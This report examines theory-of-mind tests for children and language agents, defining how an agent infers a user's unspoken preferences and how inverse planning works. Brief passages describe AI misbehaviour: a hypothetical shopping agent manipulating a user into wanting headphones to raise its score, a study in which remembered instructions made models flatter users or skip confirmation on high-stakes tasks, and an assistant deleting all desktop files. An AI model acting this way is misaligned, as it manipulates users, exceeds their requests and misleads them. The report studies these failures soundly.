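# Testing whether language agents can infer what people want but do not say

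## The false-belief test and the language agent

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Developmental psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s, mostly with short stories about someone who is wrong about where an object is. Since about 2023, AI researchers have given many of the same stories to large language models. They have also begun to build a different kind of test, in which a model working for a user must infer something the user wants but has not said. The newer tests use the vocabulary and much of the logic of the older ones.

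### Predicting from a mind and predicting from the facts

The term "theory of mind" comes from a study of a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used it for the capacity to attribute mental states, such as purposes or beliefs, to oneself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. The definition does not require the inferences to be complete or even accurate, and Premack and Woodruff set those questions aside as too difficult to test at the time.

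Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a decade of laboratory training. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage who could not reach some bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, or lay outside the bars with a box in the way, and in one tape cement blocks weighed the box down. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

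Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah credited the man with a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They also took two rival explanations seriously. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had reached and climbed for things all her life, or she might have put herself in the man's place and chosen what she would have done.

Several philosophers replied in the same journal, including Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate the objection with an example. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B looking for food. A can predict that B will go to the basket without thinking about B's beliefs, because that is where the chocolate is. As long as B's belief is true, predicting from the belief gives the same answer as predicting from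 the facts, so an experimenter cannot tell which A did. The predictions differ when B's belief is false. If someone has moved the chocolate without B knowing, an observer who goes by the facts will point to the new place, while one who goes by B's belief will point to the old one. Using the belief to reach the answer is called mentalising.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, proposed testing the chimpanzee Sarah by letting her see someone turn the key while the man is looking elsewhere, or sneak the box away while a screen hides it from him. Bennett wanted to know what she thought the man knew about this particular heater or box, since an experimenter can control her evidence about that. He claimed less for such a result than people often do, because an animal could in principle reach the right prediction by purely behavioural rules. Those rules would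 have to be "dauntingly complex" and the mentalistic route would be simple, so success would favour the mentalistic one. The argument therefore depends on complicated rules being out of the subject's reach, or at least unlikely, which is a fair assumption about a chimpanzee but a much more contentious one about a system trained on a large part of everything people have written.

### Sally, Maxi and a tube of sweets

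Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the philosophers' point into a test for children in 1983. In the story, as retold in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to point to where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Each child in the original study saw two such sketches. According to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

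Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the procedure so that they could use it with autistic children. Their version, the Sally–Anne task, became the standard one:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
2. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back.
4. The experimenter asks the belief question: where will Sally look for her marble?
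5. The experimenter also asks control questions: where is the marble really, and where did Sally put it?

The correct answer to the belief question is the basket. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's actual location. Researchers ask the control questions because a child who has lost track of the marble, or forgotten where it started, will get the belief question wrong for reasons unrelated to belief. They often drop such children from the results. Forgetting explains little of the failure, though. In Wimmer and Perner's study, only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who answered incorrectly misremembered where the object had been.

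In another useful control, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble to the box. Her belief is now true, so the right answer is the box. An agent that passes the false-belief version by always naming the first hiding place will fail this one.

Three-year-olds typically do worse on the false-belief test than they would by guessing. With two hiding places, a guesser would be right about half the time, but three-year-olds name the real location again and again. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above it during the preschool years, across countries and many variants of the task.

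The other classic false-belief test uses a misleading container. In the version that Barreau and Morton (1999) describe in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, the experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a British sweet, and asks what is inside. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils, closes it again, and asks the child what she thought was in it when she first saw it. About 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils", less than ten seconds after saying "Smarties". This unexpected-contents task can also test whether a child understands another person's false belief. In a version that Wellman and colleagues describe, the child finds sweets in a crayon box and then must say what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think it contains.

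All of these questions concern first-order beliefs, meaning what somebody thinks about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about somebody's belief, as in "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" Children can answer second-order questions about two years after they can answer first-order ones. Beliefs can be nested further, as in Premack and Woodruff's example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", but they put the human limit at about four steps. People act on second-order beliefs in ordinary requests, such as when someone leaves out a detail because she thinks her assistant already knows it.

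### Beliefs need desires

The literature on AI systems uses a few everyday words loosely, so this report defines them. A belief is something a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. A desire is something a person wants, whether or not they act on it. A preference is a desire for one option over another, such as an aisle seat over a window seat. A goal is an outcome a person is trying to bring about. An intention is a course of action a person has decided on.

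Predicting an action requires both a belief and a desire. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching expectantly through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. She would go to the kitchen instead if she thought she had left the phone there, and she would have no reason to look for it if she no longer needed it, even if she still believed it was in her purse. The search alone doesn't show exactly what she believes or wants, because she would search in much the same way for her keys.

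Premack and Woodruff had suggested that Sarah might understand the man's purpose without having any idea what he knew. Bennett thought this impossible if her evidence was the man's behaviour, because actions show what a creature wants only on some assumption about what it thinks, and vice versa. An experimenter who considers only wants or only beliefs therefore fails to control for the other.

Children seem to understand desires before beliefs. In North America and Europe, preschoolers understand that two people can want different things before they understand that two people can believe different things, and they understand false belief later still. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand that someone can be unaware of a fact before they understand that beliefs can differ, but they still understand desires first. Someone who knows that people's wants differ may still be far from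 knowing what a particular person wants.

### From stories to agents

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A language agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps. It might search the web, operate other software, or exchange messages with a user until the task is done.

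Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, to compare models. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for theory of mind with 2,860 items, each consisting of a short story, a question and a set of options with one correct answer. The answer that a test treats as correct is its ground truth. To establish it, one team member answered the items another had written, the two discussed any disagreement, and a third joined in if they couldn't resolve it. They eventually agreed on 99.4% of items. This is about as solid as ground truth gets in this field, and it helps that the characters are fictional, so no real person can later dispute the answers about what they wanted.

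Multiple-choice stories are limited as tests of agents because the model observes and answers questions but never has to act. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) class the story benchmarks as passive for this reason in their survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. A test of an agent needs someone for the agent to deal with and a way to grade what it does. Hiring people for both jobs is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the user, and an LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers or actions. Either one can distort the result. For example, one team in the survey used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to grade free-form answers to theory-of-mind questions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues caution that such a grader may be only as good as its own theory of mind.

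Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists debated the construct validity of false-belief tests for children long before anyone debated it for machines. Bloom and German argue that the Sally–Anne task demands too much besides theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Their best evidence is a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. In the version in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Three-year-olds fail this task even though nobody in it has a false belief. Older autistic children pass it but still fail Sally–Anne, which makes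 it much more plausible that their difficulty is with beliefs.

Children may also fail false-belief tests because of limits on memory. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, found that younger three-year-olds still struggled when they remembered the essential facts and the experimenters took care to prevent misunderstandings of the question. But small changes to the Smarties procedure can make a large difference. Barreau and Morton report an experiment in which children posted a picture of Smarties into a box before they saw the pencils, and 86% then recalled their earlier belief correctly. When children got real Smarties instead of a picture, and in one experiment ate them, 44% recalled it correctly, and some insisted while still eating the chocolate that they had expected pencils. Barreau and Morton propose that seeing the pencils overwrites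 the earlier belief in a young child's limited working memory unless something has already caused the child to store it.

Wellman and colleagues concluded from their 178 studies that children's understanding of the mind really changes at this age, because the age trend persisted however the task was simplified. Their data are strong evidence for the trend but don't show that it is specific to beliefs, and the photograph task is a reason to doubt that it is.

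Bloom and German also think the test misses a lot. They cite a study in which two-year-olds asked a parent for help getting a toy down from a high shelf. The children were more likely to name the toy and point to it if the parent had not seen where it went. They took account of what someone else knew, at an age when they would have failed the Sally–Anne test. In Bloom and German's view, failing the task isn't necessarily informative, but passing it is. They say a chimpanzee that passed would be "big news".

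That last inference is safe only if the subject can't reach the answer another way, and a language model may well be able to. *ToMBench* points out that psychologists published most of their theory-of-mind tests long before these models existed, so the tests were probably in the models' training data. Familiar wording would then be a shortcut that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. The argument about children was mostly over what a failure means, but with language models a pass is just as open to dispute.

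The classic stories also make clear what the character wants. Maxi wants his chocolate and Sally wants her marble, so the only open question is what each of them believes. Bennett recommended this arrangement, which is a good way to isolate belief. He wanted the chimpanzee to have plenty of evidence that the other party shared her values, so that only the other party's belief would be left to infer.

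When someone asks an agent to book a table for six on Friday, her request makes her beliefs about the situation mostly plain but leaves out some of what she wants. She hasn't mentioned that one of the guests can't manage stairs, or that she would gladly pay more for a quiet room. Sarah's task was closer to the agent's in this respect than Sally–Anne is, since nobody had told Sarah that the man in the cage wanted the bananas. But a hungry primate's desire for bananas is easy to predict, while people want different things from a restaurant. If the user never states what she wants, what would show that the agent inferred it rather than guessed what most people would like?

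## What counts as inferring an unspoken preference

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a table for six, and she is delighted when it books one in a quiet room. Her delight doesn't show why the agent chose that room. She may have complained to it about noise last month, or it may book quiet rooms for everyone.

Researchers who study unstated wants don't always separate these possibilities. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) measures whether an agent meets requirements that its user takes for granted and never mentions. An agent can meet some of these, such as preserving files that nobody would want to lose, without knowing anything about the user. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model can uncover hidden preferences by questioning the user, who then states them. Both abilities are useful, but neither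 requires the agent to use evidence about a particular person to infer what they want.

### A working definition

The following definition is this report's own. An agent infers an unspoken preference when:

1. the user has the preference and has not stated it to the agent;
2. the agent's behaviour depends on evidence about this user or this situation;
3. the behaviour would have been different if that evidence had been different;
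4. over many cases, the agent is right more often than it would be by guessing what a typical user wants.

A user can have a preference without ever having thought about it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a programmer who wants help with her code. She probably wants the model to stay in the programming language she is using, but she might not mention this even if asked to spell out her goals. She has the preference in the sense that she would object if the model switched languages.

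She may also have told someone other than the agent. If the agent finds an email in which she tells a friend "I can't stand sitting near the band", it has to infer very little. The preference still technically fits the definition of unspoken, so a good test should avoid evidence that states the preference outright.

Requiring evidence excludes lucky guesses and choices that depend on something irrelevant. For example, an agent might always choose the first table on the restaurant's list. Its choice varies with the list, but the order of the list is not evidence of what the user wants. Evidence about the user has to be connected to her preference in one of two ways. The preference may have helped produce the evidence, as with her past bookings, or the evidence may give her a reason to have the preference, as when one of her guests is on crutches.

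Agents can also mention evidence that they didn't use. A model may write "since you enjoy a quiet evening" above a recommendation it would have given anybody. The definition therefore requires that different evidence would have changed the behaviour. This requirement is a little too strict. An agent might look for a ground-floor table because of the crutches, but if the restaurant has only a ground floor, it would have made the same booking without them. It then fails the requirement despite having reasoned well. A tester can avoid this by giving the agent a real choice.

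Suppose 70 of 100 travellers want an aisle seat and 30 want a window seat. An agent that treats everyone as a typical user always books the aisle and is right 70 times. Another agent chooses seats based on each traveller's past trips. If it is right for 60 of the aisle travellers and 24 of the window travellers, it is right 84 times in total. If it is right for only 50 and 15, its total is 65. It is still responding to evidence in that case, but it would be right more often if it ignored the past trips and always booked the aisle.

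"Typical" here means typical among people who make the same request, before the agent has looked at anything else. No single booking can satisfy the condition, because it concerns a rate and one correct choice may be luck, however good the agent's explanation sounds.

### Five things that look like inference

Following an instruction is the simplest case that does not count as inferring an unspoken preference. If a woman writes "somewhere quiet, please" and the agent books the back room, it has done as she asked. Even when an instruction needs interpretation, the agent is working out what the words mean, whereas an unspoken preference is something the words leave out. Askell and Carlsmith, for example, point out that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from.

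Recall is harder to distinguish from inference, because many agents now keep notes about a user from one session to the next. If a user told the agent in March that loud rooms give her a headache, and it books a quiet one in June, it has remembered a stated preference. Tsaknakis and colleagues note that most personalisation benchmarks test whether a model can follow a preference it has already been given. The agent still has to do some inference when it decides whether an old statement applies to a new situation. Her remark about headaches probably applies to a lunch with clients, but may not apply to her daughter's birthday party.

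An agent may also be applying a norm that nearly everyone shares. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter take the request "Delete old documents to free up space" to exclude active projects and files without a backup. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a similar example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Hardly anyone wants that, so an agent can avoid it without evidence about this particular user. It may have to check which files have backups, but that doesn't require learning about the user's preferences.

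Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's review process makes such norms more common in their benchmark. Two experts review each scenario, partly to remove expectations peculiar to its author, and a scenario stays in only if both agree on it. This is a fair way to establish ground truth without a real user to consult, but it favours wants that most people have, which an agent can often supply from general knowledge.

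An agent stereotypes a user when it applies a belief about a group to that user as a member. Suppose one agent sets a new phone to large type because its owner is 72, and another does so because the owner has already enlarged the text in three other apps. Both may please him, but only the second has evidence of what he himself wants. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter include age, along with ability and health, among the user characteristics that call for adjustments. In their worked example, a user with a vision impairment wants help setting up video calls. The impairment gives that user a reason to want larger fonts, so it is a much stronger basis for inferring the preference than age alone.

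Asking, or elicitation, turns an unspoken preference into a spoken one. In an example from Tsaknakis and colleagues, a simulated user who avoids spicy food wants restaurant recommendations for a visit to Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, asked about cuisine, then about how formal the restaurants should be, and then about dietary restrictions, which led the user to mention spice. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, asked about regional cooking and local festivals first and learned of the preference on its fifth question. GPT-4o-mini learned of it sooner, but neither model had to infer the preference, because the user told them. An agent that asked about spice first because the user had sent back a curry the week before would have made an inference before asking anything.

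### The matched-cases test

If an inference depends on evidence, a tester can change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. The tester can do this with matched cases, which are two test cases that differ only in the evidence about the person's mind. Psychologists do the same when they compare a version of the Sally-Anne test in which Sally watches Anne move the marble with one in which she is away.

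Suppose a user writes, "Book the six of us a table at Carlo's on Friday at eight." Carlo's has two suitable tables free at the same price, one beside the band and one in the back room. The agent can read her past bookings and messages. She ate there twice last month with the same five friends, on a Tuesday and a Thursday, and afterwards wrote to one of them, "Tuesday was hard work. Thursday was perfect, let's do that again."

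- **Version A:** on Tuesday they sat beside the band, and on Thursday in the back room. She probably wants the back room.
- **Version B:** on Tuesday they sat in the back room, and on Thursday beside the band. She probably wants the table beside the band.

The request and the message are identical in both versions, and neither mentions music or noise, so an agent can't rely on a keyword and has to connect the message with the bookings. An agent that always picks the quieter table will be right in version A and wrong in version B.

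Testers should give credit only when an agent gets both cases in a pair right. An agent that always gives the same answer gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs, while one that picks at random gets a quarter of the pairs on average. An agent picking at random has about a one in a million chance of getting ten pairs in a row right.

A third version, without the message, shows what the agent does by default. If the agent books the back room there too, its success in version A is little evidence that it inferred the preference, and version B is the more informative test.

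Two dinners are weak evidence, since Tuesday's may have been hard work because two of the friends had an argument. A serious test would need more evenings, or a real person who could confirm which table she wanted. Matched cases are a good way to test whether an agent responds to evidence, but someone still has to establish the right answer.

### Hard cases

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe a user who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. They think an agent that just silences the phone may miss what the user meant, because emergency contacts may need to get through. A tester could repeat the request with the appointment removed from the calendar. If the agent lets emergency contacts through both times, it is applying a norm. That norm may well be a good one, since a parent at the cinema would also want her child's school to be able to reach her. If the agent lets emergency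 contacts through only when it finds the appointment, it has used evidence about the situation.

The pair doesn't show whether this user wanted the exception. She might have been looking forward to an hour when nobody could call her. The reviewers' agreement is evidence of what people generally expect, and in a written scenario there is no actual patient to ask.

An agent might suggest vegetarian restaurants to a user only because her surname is common in a region where many people are vegetarian. The agent would pass a matched-cases test on surnames, because its suggestion changes when a tester swaps the surname. If the correlation is real, the agent may also do better than a guess about the typical user. On a loose reading of the definition, this would count as inference.

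A pair of test cases that varies the user's surname fails because a surname isn't the right kind of evidence about what she wants to eat. Her tastes didn't produce it, and it gives her no reason to avoid meat. A better pair keeps the surname fixed and varies what she ordered twice last week, lamb in one version and lentils in the other. An agent that sends the lamb-eater to a vegetarian restaurant is stereotyping her by her surname.

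Some agents might start with a guess based on the surname and drop it once they see her orders. A statistician could defend this as a sensible use of a base rate. Many users would still dislike it, and one can object that it is unfair even where it improves accuracy. Under the working definition, only the improvement from her orders counts as inference.

Sometimes the user has no preference yet. Someone planning her first trip to Japan may not have a view on whether to stay in a traditional inn or a hotel, whereas the programmer would object at once if the model changed languages. An agent may predict well what the traveller will come to like, but she doesn't yet have a preference for it to infer. Matched cases don't help here, because neither version has a correct answer.

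Test designers can overlook this because they write the user's preferences in advance. In the Mumbai example, the simulated user's only listed preference was to avoid spicy food. Yet it told one model that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, and told the other that it was curious about the cooking of Maharashtra, the state Mumbai is in. GPT-4o, which played the user, apparently made these tastes up when asked. Real people can also answer questions about things they had never considered, and an agent that treats such an answer as a settled preference may give it too much weight.

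Habits and considered wishes can also conflict. Suppose a user orders takeaway five nights a week but often says she wants to cook more. On Friday evening, she asks the agent to sort out dinner. Her orders suggest she would be happy with takeaway, while her remarks suggest that, on reflection, she would rather have groceries. A tester can vary the orders and remarks separately to find out which the agent follows. But to score the agent's choice, the designer has to decide whether the ground truth is what she would choose tonight or what she would endorse on reflection, which is partly a question of values.

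Finally, an agent can create the preference that it then satisfies. A shopping agent might show someone the same headphones ten times and disparage the alternatives until he wants the headphones. If it then predicts that he will buy them, it will be right, and he will really have the preference. The definition must therefore require that the user had the preference before the agent influenced it. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by making its users more predictable.

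Matched cases with fictional users can't detect whether an agent changes what a user wants, because the preference recorded as correct stays the same whatever the agent does. A tester would have to record what real users wanted beforehand, and preferably compare them with people who never used the agent. Some influence is welcome, though. An agent that tells a traveller her favourite hotel is next to a building site may change her preference by informing her. Under the definition, the agent didn't infer her new preference, but the definition doesn't distinguish between informing her and steering her.

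### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to act on unspoken preferences, within limits. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, and in Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* the company calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish three layers of what a user wants:

- **Immediate desires** are the outcomes the user is asking for, which Claude should read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.
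- **Final goals** are the motives behind the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them.
- **Background desiderata** are the standards that a response should meet without anyone saying so, such as staying in the user's programming language.

Identifying immediate desires mostly means interpreting instructions. The other two layers include unspoken preferences, but the examples are things nearly any programmer would want. The one about programming languages does require a little evidence, since Claude has to see which language the user is writing in. None of the examples requires much knowledge of how programmers differ.

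Askell and Carlsmith also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But they also say it is unhelpful to ask more questions than a simple task needs. So Claude has to judge when a request is clear enough to act on, which takes some understanding of the user.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations and memories as evidence of what people want.

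KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German trade site, describes several rules in that subsection that match distinctions in the working definition. Under these rules, a model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. It shouldn't treat a request made in one context as a standing preference unless the user says it is one. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

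*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI criticises both models that follow instructions only literally and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her think it over, but it shouldn't act as though she had already decided against sending it. By the same standard, an agent could remind the woman who keeps ordering takeaway that she wanted to cook, but it shouldn't order groceries on the assumption that she would eventually be grateful.

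Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The criticism is fair for at least one example that KIberblick reports. A user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A model could get that right through ordinary discretion, without considering what this particular user would want.

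Both documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always do so. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models as judges to test 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such documents, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figure is mainly a reason to check behaviour directly.

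### Why the route matters

A user who wants a good table has no obvious reason to care whether the agent inferred her taste, remembered it or applied a rule, so the argument that only useful behaviour matters has some merit. An agent should not need to study a user's personality to avoid deleting her only copy of a file, and when a mistake would be serious, asking a short question is often better than inferring the answer. The working definition is also about behaviour, so an agent could satisfy it with or without an internal model of the user's mind.

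Agents that behave alike in easy cases will fail in different situations, depending on what they rely on. An agent that relies on norms will fail users with unusual tastes. One that relies on stereotypes will fail people who don't fit their group, however much they reveal about themselves. One that infers preferences from past bookings will go wrong if the user made those bookings for her boss. Someone who has only seen an agent succeed can't tell which of these failures to expect.

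The best evidence for this reply concerns memory. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared how six frontier models behaved with and without notes from earlier work, which is close to a matched-cases design. In some of the earlier sessions, users had asked the agent to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores. Agents with that memory also skipped confirmation and verification on simulated high-stakes tasks, both in coding and in everyday life. During the chores, an agent that understood the limits of the request would have behaved the same as one that stored it as a general rule.

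The same thing happened when models gave feedback. Memories of users seeking emotional support made the models more flattering when they later judged mathematical work, arguments and poems. Memories of users describing harm from uncritical feedback made the models too harsh. In both cases, the models drew a poor conclusion about what the user currently wanted from accurate information about an earlier preference.

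Lampinen's tasks were simulated, and they bear more on the distinction between recall and inference than on stereotypes or norms, where the reply still rests mostly on argument. But the finding also helps in deciding what to repair, because Lampinen traced some of the failures to how the agents wrote their notes and others to how they acted on them. If a note contains only "prefers no confirmation", the context of the request is lost. If it reads "asked to skip confirmation while renaming test files", the agent can still infer that a bank transfer is different, though it may fail to.

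## How a preference can be worked out from behaviour, and when it cannot

A traveller planning a trip decides what to do based on what she wants and believes. In inverse planning, an observer works back from what she did to the beliefs and desires that best explain it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision, in which a viewer infers the scene that produced an image. Both are hard because many causes could have produced the same evidence.

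### Bayes' rule and a train ticket

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this with numbers. For a preference, it is:

P(preference | action, beliefs) = P(action | preference, beliefs) × P(preference) ÷ P(action | beliefs)

The vertical bar means "given". P(preference) is the prior, or how likely the preference was before anyone saw the action. P(action | preference, beliefs) is the likelihood, or how likely someone with that preference and those beliefs would be to take the action. The quantity on the left is the posterior, or how likely the preference is once the action has been seen. Dividing by the overall probability of the action makes the posteriors for all possible preferences add up to one. This version assumes that knowing her beliefs about her options would not, on its own, change the observer's estimate of her preferences.

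Suppose a user picks a slow £80 train over a fast £60 flight, and an agent has to infer whether she avoids flying. One traveller in five avoids flying, so the prior is 0.2. Someone who avoids flying would pick the train with probability 0.9, and anyone else with probability 0.1. Out of 100 travellers, 18 avoid flying and take the train, and 8 others take it though they don't mind flying. The posterior probability that she avoids flying is therefore 18 out of 26, or 0.69.

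The prior is a guess about the typical user, and the likelihoods determine how evidence about this particular user changes that guess. If both kinds of traveller took the train equally often, the agent would learn nothing from her booking about which kind she is.

Baker and colleagues get their likelihoods by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the usual formula, called softmax, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × (reward − cost)), where β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the best option.

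Costs therefore affect how much a choice reveals. Suppose the time saved by flying is worth £20 to everyone. Together with the cheaper fare, this makes the flight £40 better for a traveller who doesn't mind flying. If people who avoid flying would pay £80 not to fly, the train is £40 better for them. With β at 0.055 per pound, softmax gives the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 used above.

If the train cost £120, half of those who avoid flying would take it, but only about one in eighty of those who don't mind flying would. The probability that a user who took it avoids flying would therefore be 0.91. If the train cost £40, half of those who don't mind flying would take it, and that probability would be only 0.33. A choice is better evidence of a preference when the person gave up more to make it.

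Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call the everyday version of this reasoning the naive utility calculus. On their account, people assume others try to get large rewards while giving up little, and use this assumption to work out what someone wants from what she was willing to give up or endure. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children reason about beliefs and desires in this way by the age of five, but the origin of the ability is still an open question.

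### What the traveller believed

So far the example has assumed that the user knew about the flight. Suppose instead that there is only an even chance she saw it, and that anyone who missed it takes the train. Of 200 travellers, 100 saw the flight, and 26 of those took the train, including 18 who avoid flying. The other 100 missed it and all took the train, including 20 who avoid flying. Of the 126 people on the train, 38 avoid flying, so the posterior probability that the user avoids flying falls from 0.69 to 0.30.

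By the same numbers, only 26 of the 126 people who booked the train saw the flight, so the probability that she saw it drops from 0.5 to 0.21. The agent has learned more from her booking about what she knew than about what she likes.

An observer can't infer a person's preference from an action without knowing what the person believed. Bennett made this point about the chimpanzee Sarah, and the train example shows how much a person's beliefs can affect the inference. An agent with access to the user's search results could check whether the flight was on her screen, which would be much more useful than forming another theory about her personality.

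### How people do it

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 participants animations of a small circle moving through a maze. They told the participants the circle was an alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, the alien incurs a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, so it should take a short route.

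Some of the mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap in it. In one matched pair, the alien took the same path around the end of the wall, and only the alternatives open to it differed. When the wall was solid, people thought goals A and B were about equally likely. When there was a gap, they thought B was much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

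The best version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal along the way. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been heading for at an earlier point, and the correlation was 0.95. For a version with a single fixed goal, the correlations were only 0.82 and 0.57, because it had to treat every change of direction as noise.

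But a simple rule, that the alien wanted whatever it had most recently moved towards, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence for inverse planning than they look. Better evidence comes from a few trials in which the alien's last step fitted A and B equally well, but the alien had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the model predicted, while under the simple rule the two were about equally likely.

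These aliens could see the whole maze, so observers didn't have to infer what they believed. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), observers had to infer both what a person believed and what she wanted by watching her walk around an area where food trucks might be parked, some of them out of her sight. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to what the person could perceive.

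People can also learn what someone wants from her reactions. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, gave toddlers a bowl of Goldfish crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, expecting nearly all of them to prefer the crackers. An experimenter tasted both foods, showing delight at one ("Mmm!") and disgust at the other ("Eww!"). The food she liked was the crackers for half of the children and the broccoli for the rest. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

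The 81 fourteen-month-olds tended to offer the food they preferred themselves, while the 78 eighteen-month-olds tended to offer the food the experimenter had liked, even when it was broccoli. Only the broccoli condition can separate the two strategies, because a child who assumes that everyone likes crackers will also offer the right food when the experimenter likes crackers.

The older children may have used a rule as simple as "give people what made them smile". That is a fair way to infer a preference, but it involves no reasoning about plans or costs. The age at which children understand other people's preferences is also less certain than this experiment suggests, because Hobbs and Spelke (2015) describe two bodies of evidence that support conflicting accounts.

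### Learning rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists have a closely related method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in 2000. They started with an expert's behaviour and looked for a reward function that would make it sensible.

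*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists independently arrived at almost the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning, including the softmax rule. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Pooled data like these are a good source of priors, but a particular user may have unusual reasons for avoiding a motorway.

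These methods, like the train example, depend on how people choose. If β were half as large, the two kinds of traveller would take the £80 train with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the posterior probability that the user minds flying would fall from 0.69 to 0.43. If people reliably picked the option they liked less, that probability would be 0.03, and booking the train would be strong evidence that the user doesn't mind flying.

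Nobody thinks travellers are like that. But could an observer learn that they aren't just by watching them?

### The same behaviour, opposite wants

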